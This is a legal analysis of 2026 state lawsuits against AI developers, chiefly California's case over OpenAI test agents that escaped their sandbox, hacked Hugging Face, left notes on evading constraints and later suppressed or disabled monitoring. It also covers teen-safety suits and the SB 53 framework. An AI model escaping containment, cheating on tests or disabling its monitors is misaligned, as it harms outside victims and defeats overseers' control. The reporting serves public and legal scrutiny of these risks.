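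In January, California responded to these images by opening an investigation and demanding that xAI stop. None of the thirteen state suits filed between January and November is against xAI, so no state has yet tested the argument in those cases.

A state that sued xAI would probably need a different theory from Florida's. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, but xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than its competitors and offered a "spicy" mode for adult images, so the state would have fewer safety promises to cite. The state could instead argue that releasing the tool without basic controls was itself unfair, or rely on laws against sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent, under which it would be no defence that xAI had never claimed to be careful.

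## California's case over models still in testing

California's suit against OpenAI mainly concerns a model that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI allegedly endangered outsiders with internet-connected computers, starting with Hugging Face, rather than its own customers. The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which objected to the public paying to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments".

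California alleges the same motive as Florida. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as writing that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety". But California has no advertisement to parents or failed age check to rely on. It has to persuade a court that how a company runs its own laboratory can break consumer law or amount to a public nuisance.

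### The July attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant the agents to work without internet access, but they got out of the test environment. California alleges that hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They were trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test.

OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" in its first public statement, on 21 July. It later said that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, but the tested version refused fewer requests than the one customers use.

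The fullest chronology is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What happened, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents in a shared internal system |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices unauthorised messages and internet access |
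| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; the security team opens an incident and makes repairs, and testing later resumes |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate; agents gain control of one of its research clusters |
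| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

The known damage was limited. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and got into four accounts on other services, but the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

The two sides disagree about who discovered OpenAI's role. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its published account, OpenAI says its own alert led it to the agents and it then notified Hugging Face. This disagreement probably matters less than the dates, because even if OpenAI is right, its alert came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and more than seven weeks after an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet without permission.

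### How California builds its case

California's argument begins with what OpenAI knew. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and was well aware that its models could act destructively and deceptively to complete a task. OpenAI can hardly deny knowing that the models might be good at hacking, since it was testing that ability. It has more room to dispute the claim about destructive and deceptive behavior, because a developer can know that a model is able to attack a computer when told to without knowing that it will attack one nobody mentioned.

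The state next alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards that it builds into its public products. OpenAI confirmed much of this in its July statement, saying that it had intentionally not enabled these safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason for turning off refusals and the filters that block hacking.

That does not justify failing to watch the agents. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be California's most useful evidence, because OpenAI already had monitoring that would not have interfered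 with the test. The estimate may be too generous, however, because it is for the system as of August, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors.

California then contrasts this with OpenAI's public statements, alleging that OpenAI repeatedly promised robust monitoring and secure research environments, and that these promises misled customers and the public. The exact wording and dates will matter a lot. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated" on 21 July, after the attack was over. A statement from before July that OpenAI monitored *all* of its testing would be strong evidence, but a statement that it monitored many of its training runs would have been true.

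California also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Ignoring the signs suggests recklessness and missing them suggests carelessness, and OpenAI's account lies somewhere between the two. In that account, a team saw the problem in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, so they let testing resume. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. The law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so poor communication between teams is not much of an excuse.

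Fifteen other states had already listed similar warnings in a letter to Altman on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data from simultaneous evaluations. These accounts come from unnamed sources, so they are much weaker evidence than OpenAI's own chronology.

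Finally, California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. OpenAI has admitted weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, but that does not establish that it broke a policy. California will have to identify a policy requirement that OpenAI did not meet.

The state concludes that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It wants the court to look at decisions people made, and it rejects as science fiction the description of the suit as being about models "going rogue", which Barmann (2026) uses in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. California law already bars a defendant from escaping liability by blaming an AI system's autonomy.

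OpenAI's best argument that the harm was unforeseeable is that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents escaped through software flaws nobody knew about. The August letter alleges that OpenAI never confirmed the environment was secure. Even a well-tested sandbox is a doubtful defence when the models inside are there to find unknown flaws, because courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen. OpenAI's position is also weaker for July than for May, because by July its agents had already escaped once.

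### More than 80 losses of control

California alleges that Hugging Face was one of many victims. The others it lists include databases of code that many applications use, informational websites, and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. California also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

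If that is accurate, it greatly strengthens the case. A company might explain one escape as bad luck, but 80 would suggest that its containment methods don't work. The number also seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in late July that it was finding only a "small number of cases" of models using other people's exposed credentials. OpenAI may have found more cases as its review went on, or the two figures may measure different things. "Loss of control" could cover anything from an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page to one that broke into a hospital database. The state hasn't said how many of the 80 involved an outside victim.

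The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), after the state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. California alleges that OpenAI then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that the little it did supply was mostly public or redacted. The state may therefore not know the details of every incident. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to share information.

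California sued less than seven weeks after announcing the subpoena. It could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena and waited for the documents, but a lawsuit gives it discovery as well as a chance to change OpenAI's conduct. But by suing this early, the state has made its most striking allegation before it can describe most of the incidents behind it. A list of each incident's date, target and consequence would settle most of the argument.

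### Two claims and four remedies

California is suing OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 defendants it has yet to identify. It brings two claims, one under the UCL and one for public nuisance under section 3494 of the Civil Code. Unlike Florida and Texas, it does not name Altman as a defendant.

The UCL prohibits three kinds of business practice:

- An *unlawful* practice breaks some other law.
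- An *unfair* practice may be legal but does more harm than it is worth, under one of several tests that California courts use.
- A *fraudulent* practice is likely to deceive the public.

California does not sue directly under its frontier AI law, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state could still invoke that law through the "unlawful" part of the UCL, most obviously in its allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies.

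The state asks for abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the equitable relief includes making OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate, since the model mainly responsible for the attack was never on sale. The state might argue instead that OpenAI saved money through inadequate testing, or brought other products to market sooner.

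The UCL allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every Californian who saw a misleading promise about testing, the total could be very large. The deception claim is therefore worth far more money than the claim about the tests, although the injunction may matter more than the penalties from either claim.

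### Does the law reach conduct before release?

Whether a model has been released makes little difference to a negligence claim. California generally requires people to use ordinary care in managing their property and activities, and this rule protects strangers as well as customers. A laboratory that let a dangerous virus escape could not defend itself by arguing that it had never sold the virus. OpenAI controlled the models, the computers they ran on and the decision to continue the test, so a court could easily find that it had a duty to take care.

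Compensation is harder to obtain. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence when the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A company that spends money on better security because it fears OpenAI's agents would probably face the same obstacle. Hugging Face has a better claim because the agents broke into its servers. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences. That was a request rather than a legal claim, but it gives some idea of the costs outsiders can face.

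California avoids this problem by not suing for negligence, so a judge in this case will not have to decide whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. What the company could reasonably have done will still come up. The duty question is more likely to arise in a state that sues for negligence, such as Arkansas.

Strict product liability is hard to apply to the incident because OpenAI never marketed its research prototype. Criminal hacking law is also hard to apply. As the security researcher Marcus Hutchins explains in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, it requires somebody to hack a website *knowingly*, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face at all. Delangue himself saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, but neither of California's claims requires malicious intent.

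California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is unusually broad for a consumer law. It covers business practices in general, and testing models is a large part of OpenAI's business. The law could therefore protect people who never bought anything from the company. To support a deception claim, California can cite a 2002 decision in which the state Supreme Court allowed a UCL suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The statements were about how the shoes were made, and nobody had to show that the shoes were defective. California can argue that the same reasoning applies to OpenAI's promises about how it develops its models.

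The Nike case was settled, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false. OpenAI could also argue that few people choose a chatbot because of how the company isolates its experiments. That argument is plausible for a teenager doing homework, but weaker for a bank or hospital that lets OpenAI's agents into its computer systems, because it would care a lot about whether OpenAI can control them.

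The "unfair" claim does not depend on promises. Under one common test, a court weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI has a strong argument that dangerous tests are useful, since a developer that never measured a model's hacking ability wouldn't know which protections the public version needed. I think a court could accept that argument and still find for the state, because the test's usefulness doesn't justify the lack of monitoring.

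Public nuisance law may fit model testing better than it fits products that have been sold. When states have brought nuisance claims over lead paint or opioids, manufacturers have argued that they no longer controlled the product after selling it. OpenAI cannot argue that about an experiment on its own computers, which is closer to the classic nuisance case of a polluted river.

California still has to show a danger to the public, not just to a series of individual victims. Under the Civil Code, a public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Hugging Face is one company, and a break-in there resembles an ordinary private injury. The state argues that almost any service that uses a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. This is possible, but courts are wary of nuisance claims based on harm that has not happened. The 80 incidents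 matter most here because the state can point to a pattern if many of them reached outsiders. If most were trivial, it has only one serious attack and its prediction that others will follow.

### Iowa's separate count

Iowa's suit is about ChatGPT except for the count over agent testing that Bernard and Hendrix found in the petition. Arizona makes testing part of a deception claim. In Zweifel-Keegan's summary, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to secure test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

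The difference affects what each state has to prove. Under Arizona's theory, OpenAI might have avoided liability by telling customers that its agents sometimes escaped. A claim about the testing itself could survive even if OpenAI had told everyone.

Iowa had been heading towards such a claim since the summer. It led the states that wrote to OpenAI in August, asking the company to stop all internal evaluations of this kind until it could show that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. The states also told OpenAI to preserve records of any earlier intrusions, concerns about safeguards in testing, and notes in which agents explained how to escape. Eight of the 15 states that signed the letter have now sued OpenAI, including Florida, which sued before the letter was sent.

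Iowa may find the claim harder to win than California will. Its general consumer fraud statute covers unfair and deceptive practices connected with the sale or advertisement of goods and services, while the UCL has no such limit. If Iowa relies on that statute for the agent-testing count, it must connect an experiment on an unreleased model to something OpenAI sold or advertised. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement might help, since customers could buy a version of it. California also has the advantage of suing OpenAI in its home state, while Iowa has to explain how tests run by a San Francisco company endangered Iowans.

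Zweifel-Keegan reports that the October states want injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI puts specific safeguards in place. A modest order could require OpenAI to monitor every evaluation of a model that can hack, but an order could also stop the most dangerous tests altogether, which would be closer to what a group of nonprofits wants in a separate suit. If a ban lasted long, OpenAI would know less about what its models could do when it released them.

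### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

The complaint that OpenAI has been singled out has some force, since California has sued no other developer over a loss of control. But Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). In October, the US Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent both companies demands for documents about security incidents. Even if every lab has the same problem, they may all have handled it badly.

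In August, OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype, paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures address the July failures quite directly, which weakens the state's case for an injunction more than its case for penalties.

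California replies that the danger has continued. According to Boone, the state cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI research, published about a month later, that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The October report is a serious problem for OpenAI because it concerns the same control the company had strengthened after the summer. Much would depend on whether the agents did this before or after the new rules took effect.

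OpenAI had also made commitments to California before any of this happened. In October 2025, after an investigation of about a year and a half into the company's restructuring plans, Bonta announced concessions that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Neither of the state's two claims is for breach of those concessions, but they may help explain why the state was unwilling to accept another assurance and wants a court to supervise the next set of safeguards.

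## The developers' case: safeguards were reasonable and kept improving

OpenAI argues that it took reasonable care because it built protections for young users before any state sued and has kept improving them. In its fullest statement on the October suits, the company called these protections "industry-leading" and said many other AI products lack them, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. OpenAI listed parental controls, reminders to take a break and models that adapt to a user's age.

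So far OpenAI has made this case mostly to journalists. When Florida asked for an injunction in September, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters Walker and Lotz that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that any new rules should cover the whole industry. On the day Texas sued, OpenAI did not immediately respond to Klibanoff's request for comment.

No developer appears to have asked a court to dismiss a state's suit on the ground that its safeguards were good enough. In October OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State University shooting, but on other grounds. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. That makes sense, because courts don't weigh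 evidence about safeguards when deciding a motion to dismiss. The evidence will matter later, or sooner if the Florida court holds a hearing on the injunction.

### What the companies added, and when

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate, more restricted model for users under 18 |
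| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly activity summaries for parents |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, which OpenAI says flatters users less than GPT-4o |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Principles for users under 18 in its Model Spec |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction |
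| February 2026 | OpenAI | Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens |

Age prediction is OpenAI's best answer to Florida's allegation that ChatGPT has no age check. The software estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is and when the person uses it, so a false birth date may not be enough to get the adult version. OpenAI gives the more protective version to anyone whose age is uncertain, so many of the mistakes should inconvenience adults rather than expose children. But a 14-year-old whom the software classifies as an adult with high confidence would still get the adult version.

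Some of Florida's criticism is out of date. When Attorney General James Uthmeier announced the suit in June 2026, he said OpenAI should change ChatGPT "to ensure there are parental controls", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026). OpenAI had introduced parental controls about nine months earlier. Florida's September motion also quotes a researcher who said "there are no guardrails" in reaction to testing ChatGPT, but the remark dates from August 2025.

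The Associated Press notes that all the allegations in the October suits may predate ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats. The states, however, said it was far from clear that the current version was any less dangerous. That month Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

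This disagreement should be fairly easy to settle by repeating a 2025 experiment that Florida cites, in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous. Researchers could put the same prompts to ChatGPT for Teens. A much lower share of dangerous responses would show that the new protections work, though not that OpenAI was right to release ChatGPT to teenagers without them.

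Character.AI began making its safety changes after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, died by suicide in February 2024 and his mother sued in October. It first added a pop-up and, thirteen months later, closed open-ended chat to minors. The company can argue that it tightened its rules as it learned more. It settled several families' lawsuits in January 2026, and WNYC quotes it as saying it had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers.

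Kentucky responds that Character.AI offered children a dangerous product first and restricted it later. The most useful evidence would be the company's figures on how often teenagers encountered sexual or self-harm content after they got a separate model in December 2024. If the rate hardly changed, waiting another eleven months for the ban would be hard to justify.

### "No system can be perfect"

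More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If only one in a million of them had a seriously harmful conversation in a given week, there would still be about 900 such conversations. One terrible transcript therefore shows that a safeguard failed, but not that the developer was careless. Negligence law accepts this distinction in principle.

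Google made the same argument when a family sued over the suicide of a Florida man who had become attached to its Gemini chatbot. The company told reporters that its models "generally perform well" in difficult conversations but are "not perfect", and that Gemini had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times.

But a very large number of users also makes failures predictable, which weakens this argument. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week. A company with that figure cannot treat a suicidal user as unforeseeable. The states also allege that OpenAI's staff had warned of the dangers and that some guardrails are easy to get round, which would mean the failures were not just bad luck.

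A court would learn more from the safeguards' failure rates than from individual tragedies. It would also want to know whether competitors do better and what improvements would cost. In October 2025 OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 had responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. This is real progress, but the previous version, launched that August, had failed nearly a quarter of the tests, although OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases.

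### The defence in *Raine*

OpenAI has set out its defence in most detail in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a private suit by Adam Raine's parents. It filed its answer to the complaint in a San Francisco court on 25 November 2025.

In the filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company pointed to what Raine had told the chatbot, including that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It attributed the harm partly to his "failure to heed warnings" and partly to other people's failure to respond to his obvious distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

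PC Gamer reports that OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The company said Raine had tried to get around the guardrails, and it cited a clause limiting its liability. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, found it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Raine of breaking the rules "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

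The family's figures make the 100 referrals look less impressive. Fortune (2025) reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention. It is much harder to explain why the conversations continued after OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. OpenAI can hardly blame imperfect detection for that, so it has to defend its decision about what should happen after a message is flagged.

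The family argues that OpenAI could have responded more strongly. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Cutting off a suicidal teenager might leave him more alone, a risk that doesn't arise when ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a song. That is a reasonable argument for continuing the conversation, but only if it is supportive, and a lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that ChatGPT had offered to write Raine's suicide note and encouraged him on the night he died.

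The full transcripts should resolve much of this. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the family had quoted selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family wanted only part of them to remain sealed. The timing of the referrals matters more than the total, because a hundred early referrals would be a poor defence if they became rare as Raine's condition worsened. The transcripts should also show how he got past the guardrails. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested presenting his questions as research for a story, in which case OpenAI would be blaming him for following its product's advice.

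Parts of this defence would be less useful against a state. Florida never agreed to ChatGPT's terms of use, and it can prove deception without proving what caused Raine's death. The terms might even help the state, because a parent who read that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" would not expect OpenAI to cite a limit on its liability after a teenager died.

### Learning from release

Altman's defence of early release, which Florida quotes against him, goes back at least to OpenAI's April 2023 post *Our approach to AI safety*. The company wrote that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology, so it had to learn from real use. On this view, the alternative is to develop models in private for years and then release a very powerful one with little experience of how people behave with it.

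The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering gives both sides evidence. OpenAI released it on 25 April, saw how users reacted and began withdrawing it three days later. Without a release, the company might have taken much longer to understand the problem. But OpenAI later disclosed that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It went ahead because its other tests looked good and people who had tried the update liked it. Part of what OpenAI learned from the release was that it should have listened to its testers.

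Long conversations are a better example for OpenAI. A tester who asks one dangerous question at a time can miss a problem that develops over months of daily use. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, and promised to strengthen them. By February 2026 it was using tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI can argue that it found a weakness through experience and built a test for it, but the states can reply that it could have built the test before the launch, because it was foreseeable that lonely people would talk to a friendly chatbot for a long time.

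Internal records could settle whether OpenAI needed public use to discover the weakness. Its argument is much stronger if nobody noticed the weakness until people had used the model for months than if its staff described it in 2024.

Even then, OpenAI would have to explain why learning from real use had to involve so many people. Its releases are gradual in that each model is somewhat more capable than the last, but each one can reach millions of people quickly. It could have offered GPT-4o to a few thousand adults who knew the risks, watched how their conversations developed over several months and only then admitted teenagers. This would have been slower, and a competitor might have gained customers in the meantime, but OpenAI would still have learned most of what it could from real use.

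The argument does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the more capable model involved. For that incident, the company has to rely on what it did afterwards. Besides the extra monitoring, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. In October, OpenAI said its continuing review had found nothing close to the July attack. Florida's motion, by contrast, cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, so the total is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards have improved. Comparing the number of serious incidents before and after August would provide better evidence.

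### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI can also say that it has replaced GPT-4o, the model at the centre of most of these complaints. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing flattery and emotional reliance. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost four months before Florida sued, so an injunction about that model would achieve little.

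OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it for paying customers within days because many of them wanted it back. Some had become attached to its personality, the kind of dependence the states complain about. The company then kept GPT-4o available for another six months, even though the Raine family had sued over it and OpenAI itself had said GPT-5 was better on this point.

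OpenAI had a case for bringing the model back, because adults who valued it had asked for it and abruptly taking away a chatbot that someone relies on can also cause distress. The decision is much harder to defend if teenagers could still use the model. OpenAI's records should show how many minors used it after August 2025 and what extra protections they had.

### Weighing benefits against harms

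OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to learn new skills and navigate healthcare systems. Uthmeier conceded when he announced his suit that it can be used for "good things". A fair judgement has to count those benefits as well as the deaths. The chatbot may also have helped some people in distress, who would not appear in the lawsuits because they have no reason to sue.

The benefits of ChatGPT as a whole do not justify every feature, however. A student can get help with algebra from a chatbot that does not flatter him or present itself as a friend. The states are mostly challenging weak age checks and features like these, so OpenAI would have to show that removing those features would make the product much less useful. But to rule on the complete ban for minors that Texas wants, the court would have to consider what teenagers would lose, including those who use ChatGPT only for schoolwork.

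OpenAI may already have evidence of how people respond to a less flattering version, since large companies routinely test new features on some users before giving them to everyone. If that version helped people just as well but they spent less time with it, the states' claim that OpenAI put profit first would be much more convincing. If people learned less or stopped asking for help when they needed it, OpenAI would have a good reason for its design.

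### Does liability discourage disclosure?

Much of the states' evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Florida quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and California cites the company's admission that agents had disabled monitoring. Pusateri, meanwhile, told Boone that the company's technical reports were part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem.

Developers can also object on policy grounds that the suits would discourage openness. If a state can use any safety policy or incident report against the company that published it, lawyers will advise companies to publish less and to use vaguer wording. Developers would face more claims the more they disclosed, and would be safer in court if they promised nothing. They would also learn less from one another's mistakes. Almost every state has accepted similar reasoning in medicine, limiting the use of hospitals' internal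 reviews in malpractice suits so that doctors will discuss errors frankly.

The states can reasonably reply that a promise means little if a company can break it without consequences. Parents cannot inspect ChatGPT's filters, so they depend on what OpenAI tells them. Voluntary disclosure may also leave out a lot. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, or roughly a third if both figures use the same definition.

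The objection is strongest for incident reports, because they give everyone useful information, and punishing a company for describing its own failures would discourage future reports. It is much weaker for advertising, because parents are better off if the threat of a lawsuit stops a developer from calling a product safe for teenagers when it can't support the claim. Safety frameworks are the difficult case, because companies use them both to describe what they do now and to promise what they will do later.

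The suits are too recent to show which effect is larger. Researchers could find out by checking whether specific commitments, such as a percentage of computing power or a minimum period of testing, become rarer in the safety frameworks and incident reports that developers publish from 2026 onward.

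## The case for statutory standards: published frameworks and safe harbours

A developer that fears lawsuits over its promises can promise less, unless a statute requires it to publish a safety framework. This is one reason for legislatures, rather than juries, to decide what developers must do about safety. In 2025 the California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It required the largest developers to publish frameworks.

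Statutory standards are also arguably fairer than jury verdicts. A jury judges one company's release after somebody has died, when the danger seems obvious, and juries in Florida and Idaho could disagree about whether the same week of testing was adequate. A legislature can hear from engineers before anything goes wrong and then apply one rule to every developer, including those that no state has sued. Developers would then know before a launch how much testing is enough. In its reply to Florida's injunction request, OpenAI similarly said that new rules should cover the whole industry.

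State laws passed so far fall well short of a statutory safety standard. California and New York require the biggest developers to write their own safety standards and follow them. Texas and Utah offer safe harbours, which protect a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Colorado planned something similar but dropped the plan. None of these laws would give OpenAI a defence to the main claims that states have brought against it.

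### The release standard that California rejected

California nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February. He had amended it twice by early April (California Legislature, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024). The final version would have prohibited a developer from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack.

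Under the final bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so good safeguards would have helped a developer but not guaranteed that it won.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no release standard but still defines the models it covers by their size. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53 as a "strategic shift" after critics attacked SB 1047 for heavy-handed mandates.

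### SB 53: follow your own framework

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The Act covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on *large frontier developers*. These are companies that have trained or started training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

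*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), available in full in AGORA, requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will get round its oversight. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

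On each subject, however, the developer only has to describe its approach. The Act sets no minimum amount of testing and no acceptable level of risk. A developer could arguably comply by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. The Act has more force once the framework is public, because a developer that departs from its framework breaks the law. The state does not have to show that anyone relied on the framework or was harmed by the departure.

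Catastrophic risk is also defined narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Adam Raine's death falls outside this definition, as would the deaths of a thousand teenagers after separate conversations.

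SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was also reasonable in the circumstances. This is more lenient than the UCL, under which honest belief is no defence. However, the exception does not apply to UCL claims, and the attorney general can sue under that law instead.

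Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, the company may not have had to report any of them on that ground.

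Another category in the Act fits the recent incidents better. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents that suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI might qualify, although the company could dispute whether they meet each part of that definition.

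Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, which partly addresses the worry that disclosure invites lawsuits. But nothing in the Act stops the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it, and the Act has no equivalent of the protection that most states give to hospitals' internal reviews.

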